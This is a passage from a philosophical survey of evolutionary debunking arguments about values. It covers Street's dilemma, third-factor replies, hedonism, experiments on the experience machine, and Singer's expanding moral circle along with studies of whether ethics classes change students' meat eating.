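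Many realists would offer pain as a counterexample, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street mentions patients who say that, after certain drugs or operations, they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. If "pain" means only the sensation, it is hard to see why it would be bad for a patient who doesn't mind it or even enjoys it. If "pain" means a sensation that the person dislikes, its badness depends on the person's attitude.

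Street concludes that we should give up realism, but not that we should give up our values. On her view, breaking a leg is still bad. Selection led us to think so, and the judgement holds up when we examine it in light of our other values, which is roughly all that its truth requires on the kind of theory she favours. A mother who accepts Street's argument has no reason to value her child's life less, though she may have to change her mind about what makes it valuable.

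Street adds that the same problem arises from any good scientific explanation of our values that doesn't mention independent truths about value, including one based on upbringing or learning rather than evolution.

Kahane points out that a debunker, too, has to assume that there are objective truths our beliefs could get wrong. If values come from what people ultimately care about, it makes no sense to object that people came to care about those things through a process that doesn't track the truth. Oddly, this means that someone who changed their mind about the abstract question of whether values are objective might have to give up their views about self-interest or the treatment of strangers, even though they had learned nothing new about either.

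### What realists can reply

One reply is to doubt the causal premise that selection explains our values. Kahane notes that values differ greatly between and within cultures, and that differences in factual belief don't fully explain this. Selection is therefore very unlikely to explain all of them straightforwardly. If it explains only some, and we can tell roughly which, we should trust those less and leave the others alone. The dispute over savannas and flowers shows how hard it can be to establish an evolutionary explanation of even one taste. But Street's argument needs only a rough evolutionary explanation of our values, and few people would deny that selection played a large part in making us dislike injury and love our children.

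Another reply is that even if the evolutionary story is true, selection led us to true beliefs about value anyway. In the best-known version, David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that valued whatever helped them to survive. If survival is good, many of the things they valued really were worth valuing, although no truth about value caused them to think so. Philosophers call this a "third-factor" explanation because a third thing, here survival, connects our beliefs with the truths they are about.

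Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, makes a similar argument but considers two cases. If pain is bad, selection gave us a true belief by making us think so. If pain isn't bad, we are badly mistaken about value, but we would be mistaken however we came by our belief. Evolution gives the realist nothing new to worry about in either case.

Third-factor explanations can seem circular. A brainwashed cult member could argue in the same way that the leader is great, that brainwashing makes people think he is great, and that brainwashing therefore leads people to the truth. Defenders answer that any argument for the reliability of our beliefs has to assume some of them. *Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) reports their point that we can't show our perceptual or mathematical beliefs to be reliable without relying on some of them either.

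Street can explain why her argument doesn't also undermine perception. We can't explain why it was useful for our ancestors to believe that there was a fire in front of them without mentioning the fire, which could have burned them, but we can explain why it was useful to think that children matter without saying that they do. Mathematics is harder for a debunker because numbers have no physical effects on anyone. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds arguments with the same structure about mathematics, logic, colour, religion and much else. Someone who gives up their values because of such an argument ought to be able to explain why they still accept arithmetic.

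### Debunking partiality and sparing benevolence

Some philosophers want to use debunking more selectively. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it was equally rational to pursue one's own good and to promote everyone's good impartially. These two principles often conflict, and Sidgwick never found a way to choose between them.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, think we can use evolution to decide between favouring ourselves and being impartial. Selection explains why we favour ourselves and our families, so we shouldn't put much weight on how obvious this seems. Selection doesn't explain the belief that one person's good matters no more than another's, since a parent who acted on that belief would give strangers what could have gone to their own children. They think we recognise this principle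 through reason, which selection favoured because it was useful in general.

Kahane grants all this for the sake of argument but argues that the surviving principle, which requires us to count everyone's good equally, doesn't specify what that good consists of. For that we need other beliefs, such as that suffering is bad, and few beliefs about value have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If such an explanation undermines the belief that we should favour our families, it also undermines the belief that suffering is bad, leaving no account of the good for the principle to apply to. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that the belief about suffering survives because it also seems true on careful reflection, but parents can say the same about their special duties to their children.

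Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself, sometimes use debunking against their rivals and have to face the same difficulty.

It also doesn't help much that impartial concern goes further than anything selection would have produced. In his earlier paper, Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard isn't special and that he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting some grass is pointless, so is counting all of it. Likewise, if debunking discredits our concern for those close to us, extending that concern to everyone doesn't make it justified.

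Kahane suspects that anyone who purged their beliefs of evolutionary influence would reach much stranger views than Singer's. The views of the good life that are hardest to explain by evolution include ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths, celibate communion with God, and a life devoted to beauty, which might even revel in pain. He doesn't recommend any of these, and he thinks people who care about suffering should avoid debunking arguments.

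In a December 2025 paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Roger Crisp says he thinks pure egoism can resist debunking at least as well as pure benevolence can. Selection favours a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's relatives, so it doesn't directly explain either principle. If someone says that looking after oneself was useful to our ancestors, an egoist can answer that arithmetic was useful too, which hardly undermines the belief that 7 + 5 = 12. Crisp also suspects that most rational people would find it self-evident that they owe more to their own children, though Sidgwick was certain that this isn't self-evident.

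Crisp has nevertheless become more doubtful about self-interest, whose rationality he defended in 2006. He imagines one planet where rational beings throw away something of value for no reason, and another where they give up their own good for others and don't care whose good it is. The beings on the first planet seem more irrational to him. He is now more inclined to think that evolution explains away the appeal of self-interest than that of general happiness. But much of his support for this view comes from the planet comparison, which concerns what the two principles recommend, not where they came from.

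### Can a desire be mistaken?

The arguments so far are mostly about beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad or that we owe more to our children. But a father who loves his daughter may want her to be well without having any view about whether her welfare is objectively valuable. In the example of the friend who says yes to everything, the friend's answer was worthless as evidence for a claim that could be true or false. The father's desire doesn't seem to involve such a claim, so it is hard to see what his love could be bad evidence of.

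Philosophers who follow David Hume think that wanting a thing for its own sake can't be rational or irrational. If they are right, learning where such a desire came from can't discredit it, just as learning the cause of a headache can't discredit the headache.

To extend the argument from beliefs to desires, a debunker must also assume that even a desire for something for its own sake has a standard of correctness it may fail to meet. Joshua Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, calls this standard a fittingness condition. A belief is fitting if it is true, and a fear of bears is fitting only if bears are dangerous. On his account, facts about a mental state's origin debunk it when they leave us without a plausible explanation of how it could have come to be fitting.

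An irrelevant cause isn't enough reason to give up a value or belief. Schechter was once hungry, looked in the fridge and noticed that the bulb had burned out. His hunger led to this belief and had nothing to do with the bulb, but the belief is still reasonable because he saw the bulb. Now suppose he has learned about Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, from an eminent astrobiologist, and then hears that the astrobiologist enjoys misleading people who aren't scientists. He had a good explanation of how his beliefs about Europa could be right, and the news undermines it.

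Schechter thinks the same thing can happen to a desire. A man at a party might want to dance like a chicken for its own sake, without expecting to enjoy it or amuse anyone. If he then learns that an entertainer hypnotised him earlier in the evening, Schechter thinks it becomes less rational for him to have the desire. If that is right, there must be some standard that a desire for something for its own sake can fail to meet.

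Schechter is sympathetic to this conclusion, although his theory of debunking doesn't depend on it. Joyce (2013) argues in *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* that a debunking strategy can work even if moral judgements aren't beliefs, and Schechter cites him as extending the strategy to emotions, likings and dislikings. Other philosophers, such as Alex Gregory, hold that desires are beliefs about what we have reason to do. These philosophers need an extra premise less, because such beliefs can be false.

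How much all this threatens an evolved value depends on the standard the value has to meet. Schechter mentions the possibility that a desire is fitting only if its object is good. If "good" means good independently of what people want, Street's dilemma applies to the father's love for his daughter, and the third-factor replies could be used to defend it.

Schechter suggests that the desire should really be due to the person, or that the person should ratify it, and perhaps that satisfying it shouldn't do them great harm. The party guest's desire looks doubtful by this standard, but the father's love for his daughter doesn't, because it fits with nearly everything else he cares about and he would stand by it. The entertainer interfered with a man who already had his own wants, whereas selection helped produce the wants that make the father who he is.

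Schechter considers an evolutionary argument against our basic motivations in general and doesn't think it succeeds. He suspects there is a good explanation of how these motivations came to suit our circumstances. He also thinks hunger and thirst aren't the kind of thing anyone can debunk, so the argument wouldn't undermine some innate drives even if it worked against desires.

The party guest example may also prove less than Schechter hopes. The guest presumably has other desires, such as not to look ridiculous and not to be controlled by someone else, and these could explain why learning about the hypnotist puts him off dancing. If he instead happily went on dancing like a chicken for years, a Humean would ask what mistake he was making.

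Another of Schechter's examples is closer to the woman who learned Italian for a posting to Milan. A man discovers that he prefers jazz to pop because he wanted to be different as a teenager. He once had an ulterior motive for listening to jazz, but now he just likes it. Schechter includes this among the cases where learning a desire's origin seems to cast doubt on it, but reports that people have resisted this example more than any other. The man has had years to find out what he likes about jazz, whereas the party guest had wanted to dance like a chicken for less than an evening.

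## Is pleasure all that would remain once acquired desires are removed?

The man who took up jazz to be different from other teenagers presumably kept listening because he enjoyed it. Many acquired desires have similar enjoyment in their history. Children who read for praise enjoyed the praise, and Mill's miser must once have enjoyed what his money bought. Hedonists can therefore reply to the emptying argument that the desire for pleasure would remain even if a reflection procedure discarded every desire that people acquired because its object had led to pleasure.

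### What introspection seems to show

Pleasure also seems to need no outside justification. Someone resting tired legs in a soft bed can tell that it feels good without a theory of how the feeling evolved.

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu turns this into an argument by first trying to eliminate every other moral belief, starting from how deeply people disagree about morality. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu assumes that moral facts are objective, so when two people disagree about one, at least one of them is wrong. If disagreement is widespread, so is error, and whatever produces most of our moral beliefs must be unreliable. We should infer that our own moral beliefs are produced in the same unreliable way as other people's,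 just as we infer that we have an appendix because other people do.

Sinhababu concludes that we should keep only moral beliefs that come from an unusually reliable process. Moral intuition isn't one, since it produced much of the error in our moral beliefs. Reflective equilibrium doesn't help either, because making our moral beliefs agree with one another is pointless if we shouldn't have held them to begin with.

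Sinhababu thinks that looking inward to see what an experience is like does pass. In his view, we can tell that pleasure is a good experience just as we can tell that seeing a lemon's yellow is a bright one. When he doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something tasty and is convinced again. He attributes some people's belief that sexual pleasure is bad to guilt or disgust rather than to what they find when they examine the pleasure itself. He thinks other people's pleasure is good too, because anyone who had exactly the same experience would also be having a good one.

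This shows only that we can't know whether friendship and fairness have value of their own. Sinhababu expects hedonism to keep feeling wrong even to people who accept it, just as an optical illusion looks the same after we learn the truth.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also came to defend hedonism. *The Point of View of the Universe*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of their 2014 book of the same name, reports that they defend Sidgwick's view that only happiness, the balance of pleasure over pain, is good. On this view, pleasure is a feeling that the person having it takes to be desirable. Hedonism gives them the account of the good that Kahane said their impartial principle lacked, though he also thinks evolution explains our belief in that account all too easily. Bramble disputes this on their behalf. One reason to doubt Kahane's explanation is that pain already makes a child snatch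 her hand off a stove, so the further belief that pain is bad may have added little to anyone's chances of survival.

### Aims, causes and goodness

Arguments for hedonism often run together three claims about pleasure. Take a mother who wants her sick daughter to recover:

- **All desires aim at pleasure.** The mother wants the recovery only because it will please her. Philosophers call this psychological hedonism.
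- **Pleasure caused all desires.** She may want the recovery for her daughter's sake, but she came to care because being with her daughter had been pleasant.
- **Only pleasure is good.** The recovery is good only because of the pleasure it brings or the suffering it ends, whatever the mother wants and however she came to want it.

None of these claims implies either of the others. The argument that only pleasure would remain depends on the claim about causes, at least for acquired desires. It also has to assume that people innately want pleasure and nothing else. It doesn't depend on psychological hedonism, which would make it unnecessary to filter desires by origin. If we wanted our friends to be well only for the pleasure it gave us, that desire would be instrumental, like wanting the car keys, and we could remove it without asking about its history. Nor can the argument assume that only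 pleasure is good, since that is what it is meant to establish.

Sinhababu's argument doesn't depend on how desires arose. But its conclusion is that we should give up beliefs about what is good, not desires. A father who simply wants his daughter to be well has no such belief to give up, so he could accept every step of the argument and still want her to be well.

In sermons published in 1726, the English bishop Joseph Butler attacked psychological hedonism by pointing out that many pleasures come from getting something we already wanted. Suppose a Blue Jackets fan and a tourist watch the team score a winning goal. The fan is delighted because she wanted her team to win, while the tourist, who doesn't care, feels very little. The fan's pleasure depends on her desire for a win, so that desire can't simply be a desire for the pleasure.

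A hedonist might reply that the tourist could pick a side to make the game more exciting. People do this, but it works only if she starts to care who wins. She would have acquired the desire for the sake of pleasure, but it would be a desire for her side to win. Butler's argument also doesn't apply to many pleasures, such as a sweet taste or a massage, which don't seem to require an earlier desire.

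It does less to weaken the claim about causes. The pleasure of winning can't have produced the fan's first wish to win, but the pleasure of the crowd's noise or of an evening with a friend might have. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson don't think any of the traditional philosophical arguments refutes psychological hedonism. Lemos (2004), in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, replies that a more recent argument does.

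### Would people choose the machine?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you like. You would think you were making a friend or writing a great novel while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, which would suggest that they want more than pleasant experiences.

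Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the question to students, and most of them did refuse. But people often prefer things to stay as they are simply because they are used to them, a tendency known as status quo bias. To test for it, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked participants to imagine learning that they had been connected to a machine by mistake and had spent their lives in it. They could stay, with no memory of being told this, or leave for real life. He told one group nothing about that life, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

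In these versions, status quo bias favours the machine instead of reality. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other for good. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

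| Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Plug into Nozick's machine or stay out | 79 | 84% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for prison | 24 | 13% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for an undescribed life | 24 | 54% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 90% |

De Brigard concluded that refusing Nozick's machine isn't evidence that people value being in touch with reality. His groups were small. He also didn't give any of them Nozick's original question, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording and how much from the people. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that leaving the machine meant losing every relationship the participants thought they had.

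De Brigard's results don't support psychological hedonism much either. Slightly more than half of one group chose to leave the machine for a life they knew nothing about, although status quo bias should have kept them in it and someone who wanted only pleasure had no obvious reason to leave. Half of another group turned down a wealthy life in Monaco, which doesn't look like an attempt to get as much pleasure as possible, though some may have doubted that wealth would make them happier.

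The small majority who chose the machine for Boris in Weijers's study need not be hedonists. Rowland points out that people can value both pleasure and reality, and give up one for enough of the other. Suppose Boris's life would contain 10 units of pleasure in the machine and 6 in reality, and someone thinks contact with reality is worth another 3. They will choose the machine for him, because 10 is more than 6 + 3. If both lives contain 10 units of pleasure, the same person will choose reality, because 10 + 3 is more than 10. Rowland's figure of 90% fits this explanation.

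However, a choice between equally pleasant lives can't show how much people care about reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this the freebie problem. Someone who is almost certain that only pleasure matters can still choose reality just in case, because they give up no pleasure by doing so. It also criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suspect that people prefer the real life because it does some good in the world, which is a moral advantage rather than a benefit to the person living it.

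People may value reality partly for the other people in it. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) offered 140 Americans a place in a machine that would provide enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 58% thought it best to stay out. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would have no further contact with them, and only 32% of this group thought it best to stay out. The difference would make sense if many people wanted their actual friends and not just the experience of having them, but a hedonist would expect it too, because life without friends is less pleasant.

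Participants also seem to object less to artificial pleasure than to an artificial world. In a study described in the encyclopedia, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* (Arrieta Zefferino), a study of choices made for somebody else, reports that 22% of participants treated that person's welfare as depending only on what they believed, 42% treated it as independent of their beliefs, and 29% cared about both.

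These findings make it unlikely that everyone wants only pleasure, but they are a rather indirect measure of terminal values. Participants in the Boris studies said what would be best for him, and people can want things that aren't best for themselves. A parent might stay out of the machine to look after a child while thinking that life inside would be better for the parent. Even if most people value reality for its own sake, it doesn't follow that they are right to.

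The experiments also don't show where a preference for reality came from. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. For example, children who find out what is really going on usually get more of what they enjoy, so they could learn to care about the truth. This may explain what causes the preference, but an adult who now gives up pleasure to stay in touch with reality isn't aiming at pleasure, just as the rats that kept working for a light after they stopped wanting the food weren't aiming at food.

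### Liking without wanting

If pleasure caused all our desires, we might expect an animal that enjoys something to want more of it. Berridge and Robinson describe a 1989 experiment that separated enjoying something from wanting it. Rats, monkeys, apes and human babies make similar faces when they taste something sweet, so researchers can use a rat's expression as a sign of whether it likes the taste. Berridge and his colleagues thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, caused this liking. They used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, then gave the rats sugar, expecting fewer signs of pleasure.

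The rats reacted to the sugar just as healthy rats do. They had apparently lost only their motivation. Facial expressions are only indirect evidence of feeling, but if the rats enjoyed the sugar, enjoyment alone wasn't enough to make them want it.

The experiment complicates the idea that pleasure would remain once acquired desires are removed. A reflection procedure works with what people want, and a brain that likes sweet things doesn't necessarily contain a desire for the feeling of liking them. The experiment doesn't rule out that pleasure helps form the desires of healthy animals. It is also compatible with the view that only pleasure is good, since the sugar may have tasted as good as ever.

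A newborn has acquired hardly any desires, yet it wants milk and warmth. Its behaviour can be explained without supposing that it really wants the pleasure these bring, and it presumably has no concept of pleasure. Without their acquired desires, adults might still want similar things, along with novelty, which monkeys and rats seek without having learned that it leads to other rewards. If Byrnes is right about innate social rewards, adults may also keep some concern for other people.

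### Pleasure and pain evolved too

Pleasure and pain have evolutionary functions, as the taste for sugar illustrates. Burns hurt because ancestors who felt pain from burns pulled away faster. Street asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed feeling its bones break, which would have left few descendants. So if we remove desires because they evolved to serve some function, we must remove the desire for pleasure and the aversion to pain along with friendship and curiosity.

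A hedonist could remove only the desires that people acquired during their own lives. This would keep pleasure, but also everything else that people want innately. To end up with pleasure alone, the hedonist needs a reason other than origin to keep it and discard the rest.

One possible reason is that evolution explains which things we enjoy but not whether enjoyment is good. If we had evolved to enjoy rotten meat, a hedonist would think the pleasure of eating it just as good as the pleasure we now get from other food. Sinhababu adds that our belief in pleasure's goodness is a by-product of selection for reliable introspection. Creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed bad beliefs about their surroundings and died young. Once our ancestors could introspect reliably, they could also learn that pleasure is good. Street thinks by-product explanations only postpone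 the problem, because a realist still has to explain how the underlying ability came to be connected with truths about value. Sinhababu answers that pleasure's goodness is a feature of the experience itself, so we can detect it by observing our experience.

This answer depends on inferring "this is good" from "this feels good". A critic can accept that we learn through introspection how pleasure feels, but deny that we learn anything that way about what is worth pursuing. Joe Carlsmith, who has written an essay against this kind of argument, denies that we have special, direct access to the goodness of pleasure that puts it on firmer ground than other values.

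Sinhababu tries to fill the gap with a theory of what moral feelings represent. If you feel sad on seeing a sad friend, your feeling represents hers correctly because the two are alike. He thinks that to call something good is to say that hope and delight represent it correctly. Hope and delight are pleasant, so what they represent correctly must be pleasure or an increase in it. He admits that he states this theory without defending it. Someone who is delighted at a friend's recovery may well think the delight is about the friend, not the total amount of pleasure in the world.

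Drugs that stop patients from minding a pain raise a further problem. Street imagines one so effective that a man with a broken leg comes to enjoy the sensation. He still has reason to let the leg heal, because he wants to walk, but it is hard to believe he is mistaken to like how it feels. Street thinks the value of pleasure depends on the person's attitude, just as the badness of pain does.

Sinhababu objects that Street doesn't treat pleasure and pain as "hedonic tones", the good feeling he thinks all pleasures share and the bad feeling he thinks all pains share. He could say that the drug changed the tone of the man's experience without changing the rest of the sensation. But if a bad tone wouldn't be bad for someone who didn't mind it at all, then its badness depends on the person's attitude.

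Many hedonists could accept this. On De Lazari-Radek and Singer's definition, whether a feeling is a pleasure already depends on how the person having it regards it. Pain would still be bad for someone who believed that suffering was good for the soul, as long as it hurt and they hated the feeling. But if disliking a sensation is enough to make it bad, hedonists have to explain why a father's love for his daughter isn't enough to make her welfare good.

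## Can reasoning extend an evolved value beyond its original function?

A father's love for his daughter has an obvious evolutionary explanation. But people also send money to families in countries they will never visit, and some go without meat for the sake of chickens. Neither the families nor the chickens can return the favour, and the money could have gone to relatives. If this concern grew out of love for kin and friends, it now extends well beyond the relationships that explain how that love began.

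Peter Singer thinks reasoning extended altruism from kin and community to strangers, while others give more credit to safety, trade and institutions. If better reasoning widens some values, a procedure that has people reflect on their values might give them more to care about, but it might also lead them to drop the original concern.

### From sharing nuts to sparing animals

Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) begins with animals that look after their relatives and return favours. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without having to explain itself, but people can talk, so they have to deal with questions. Suppose a woman takes nuts that someone else in her tribe gathered, but says nobody may take hers. The others will ask what the difference is. "It benefits me" won't satisfy them, because any of them could say the same.

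She needs a reason the whole group could accept. She might say that great warriors deserve more nuts. This may be self-serving, but it commits her to giving extra nuts to anyone who fights as well as she does, and to taking fewer when she is old and weak.

People next apply the same demand to whole groups. If "because it's me" and "because it's my village" are not good enough reasons, Singer asks why "because it's my society" should be. For a long time people thought it was. The Hebrew Bible tells Israelites not to enslave their impoverished countrymen, but lets them buy slaves from the nations around them. Plato argued that Greeks at war shouldn't enslave other Greeks, but left them free to enslave non-Greeks.

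Singer then asks the same question about species. A mouse has an interest in avoiding pain, though not in getting an education, and he thinks its pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human. He extends this concern only to creatures that can feel, because when he imagines being a tree that someone is cutting down, he finds nothing to take into account.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator whose top is out of sight. People who count nuts will eventually need to divide them, and will discover fractions when the division doesn't come out even. Natural selection may explain why our ancestors could count, but the existence of fractions follows from what numbers are. Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way, starting as a practical ability and leading to conclusions that no longer had much to do with survival.

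The comparison is weak in one respect, because "everyone should put their own society first" treats all societies alike and so can be held without contradiction. Singer accepts a rule of this form for families, under which I may do more for my children as long as you may do more for yours. He also admits that "everyone should pursue their own interests" is consistent.

His objection is that a group needs a reason to adopt such a principle. If the reason is that everyone will be better off, then the principle really rests on equal concern for everyone's interests. If the principle is supposed to be true whatever its effects, it requires moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, and in 1981 he found such truths too mysterious to believe in. By 2011 he had become more open to them, which makes it harder to dismiss rival principles this way. So consistency rules out some excuses for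 ignoring strangers, but equal concern for everyone requires a further premise.

People also have to want to act on the conclusion. Singer explains this desire by arguing that using a tool can change a person's purposes. People built cars to get to places, then found that they liked driving and went out on Sunday afternoons just to drive. Similarly, people may first reason impartially to defend themselves to others, then discover that they want to live by the results. The wish to be impartial would then have begun as instrumental and persisted for its own sake.

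Singer thinks people's discomfort at their own inconsistencies supplies much of the motive for following moral arguments. But he concedes that a careful hypocrite, who uses moral argument only to impress others, has no inconsistency to get rid of. And most people are only weakly moved by such arguments. When Singer was writing, more than a million people a year gave blood in Britain, without payment and without knowing who would get it, though 94% of the population didn't. Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors why they had first given blood, and fewer than 2% gave a reason that sounded self-interested.

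### What evolutionary accounts leave unexplained

The blood donors show that people help strangers who can't repay them, though not that reasoning led them to do it. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), approach the question from the other side, by asking how much of present-day morality evolutionary explanations can account for. They pick out four things that many people now believe and that governments spend money on:

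- Cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal itself, not just its owner.
- A person's race or sex is no reason to give them fewer rights.
- All human beings have certain rights, whatever the laws of their country say.
- People who can neither help nor threaten the rest of us, such as some severely disabled people, still have a claim on us.

On the usual evolutionary account, morality spread because it helped group members cooperate, often against other groups. It is hard to see how these four beliefs would have helped. A prehistoric band that refused to exploit animals would have lost meat, hides and labour, and one that respected its enemies' rights would have been at a disadvantage in war.

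Wide moral concern may benefit those who have it now, even if it didn't in the past. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that ignoring the poor and oppressed is imprudent because they increasingly have the technology to retaliate. Buchanan and Powell answer that the harms of global inequality still fall mostly on the poor. Prudence is an even weaker explanation for concern about farm animals, which can't retaliate at all.

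Wide concern could also be a side effect of abilities that evolved for other reasons, as Pinker thinks music is. But this account would have to explain the delay, since humans had those abilities for tens of thousands of years before many of them held all four beliefs. Television might also trigger a sympathy that evolved for people nearby. Yet physical closeness has often failed to protect people. Most victims of the Rwandan genocide died within arm's reach of their killers, many of whom were their neighbours.

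Buchanan and Powell conclude that any good explanation must include what they call "open-ended normativity". This is the ability to examine a moral rule, decide that its limits are arbitrary, and change both the rule and one's behaviour, even if doing so lowers one's reproductive success.

Naming an ability doesn't explain much, however. Darwin had already written that reason would lead people to extend their sympathies from the tribe to the nation, and then to all nations. Buchanan and Powell object that this shows only how wider concern was possible, without explaining why it developed in some societies and not in others. The same objection applies to the ability they propose. Singer's account has a similar problem, because people were reasoning long before their concern widened. Both accounts therefore need some further factor to explain when and where it did.

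### Armour that grows when predators are near

Some water fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour slows a flea and uses energy, so fleas in safe water do better without it. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders works in much the same way. It protected our ancestors where strangers brought violence, disease or competition for food. Elsewhere it deprived them of trading partners, allies and people to marry. Selection would then have favoured people who became suspicious of outsiders when there were signs of danger, and more relaxed when there weren't.

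On this view, wide moral concern is a "luxury good", which becomes common and lasts only where people feel fairly safe. It can shrink if the dangers return or if people merely believe they have, and some leaders have an interest in encouraging that belief.

Buchanan and Powell cite experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which players divide a sum of money. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat strangers fairly. This may be because anyone who buys and sells for a living learns that cheats lose customers, rather than because they care more about strangers. Other researchers have found more hostility to outsiders in places with more infectious disease, but such places differ in many other ways.

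Psychologists have a more direct measure of how widely people care, the Moral Expansiveness Scale. As *Moral expansiveness short form* explains, it allows for degrees, whereas Singer's circle has only an inside and an outside. People sort 30 things, including a close friend, a dolphin and a coral reef, into four zones. According to *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, each thing scores 3 in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside. Someone who puts ten things in the inner circle, ten in the outer circle, five on the fringes and five outside scores 55 out of a possible 90.

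*Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) compared the size of people's moral circles across 36 countries. Circles were smaller where people trusted others less, thought society was breaking down, or perceived more economic inequality. Actual income inequality made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that people respond to the dangers they perceive, though the study doesn't show whether distrust narrows concern or the other way round. It also measures what people say matters, which may not be what they would make sacrifices for.

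Even if safety and trade widen moral circles, they don't explain everything on Buchanan and Powell's list. A flexible suspicion of outsiders would have let our ancestors get along with useful strangers, but it wouldn't have given them a reason to care about hens. Good conditions seem to make wider concern possible, but something else has to produce it.

### Does argument change what people do?

If reasoning does extend evolved values, people who reason about ethics for a living should behave better than the rest of us. Scientific American reports that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found ethics professors to be no different from other professors in how often they voted, gave blood or returned library books. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) also reviewed the evidence on students. Two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations to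 student charities suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but he thought this was too little evidence to settle the matter.

Schwitzgebel then ran a better test with Brad Cokelet and Singer himself, reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the other read one on giving to charity. Students could also watch a video on their topic, and then they discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. Without telling the students, the researchers collected nearly 14,000 receipts from the campus meal cards of almost 500 of them.

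Among students who had discussed meat, the share of meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, a drop of about one meat meal in seven. It stayed at 52% among those who had discussed charity. Schwitzgebel had expected no effect. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound in the two months of data the researchers had. In the meat group, 43% agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the charity group.

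The video was a possible problem, because pictures of suffering animals might persuade people without any argument. In the follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss the philosopher James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism, and showed only half of them footage of factory farms. The share who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who had seen the footage and those who hadn't. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of their campus food purchases, but didn't fall among students who hadn't had the lessons. The footage may have made the change in purchases somewhat larger.

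This is good evidence that an hour or two of ethics teaching can change what some people buy, but weaker evidence that the logic of the argument caused the change. Students who discuss meat with their classmates also learn what those classmates disapprove of, and a teaching assistant's enthusiasm may influence them too. An experiment could separate these influences by giving some students a bad argument for the same conclusion, presented with equal enthusiasm.

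Psychology offers another reason to doubt the power of argument. In a 2011 afterword, Singer discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said it was wrong, then gave reasons the story had already ruled out, such as the risk of an abnormal child. Many ended up saying they just knew. Haidt thinks reasoning usually comes after a moral judgement and serves to defend it.

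Singer prefers an example from another psychologist, Paul Bloom. Three-month-old babies prefer faces of the race they see most often, but many adults reject racial discrimination and support laws against it. These adults have somehow overruled an early preference, and Bloom thinks reasoning must have been involved.

Feelings can also widen concern without argument. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* links awe, which makes people feel small, to a larger moral circle. Children's concern widens as they grow up, according to *The developmental origins of moral concern*, but they also gain experience of other people as well as the ability to reason.

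### Laws that widened and narrowed

Some historical changes were larger than the change in students' lunches, but their causes are harder to establish. One of Singer's examples is the old rule in parts of Europe that foreigners couldn't inherit property. If a German who owned a house in France died, the French state took it. In 1790 the revolutionary National Assembly abolished the rule because it conflicted with the brotherhood of man. Within a few years the Code Napoléon limited the right to inherit to foreigners whose own countries treated the French equally well. France removed this restriction in 1819, and Britain gave foreigners equal inheritance rights only in 1870.

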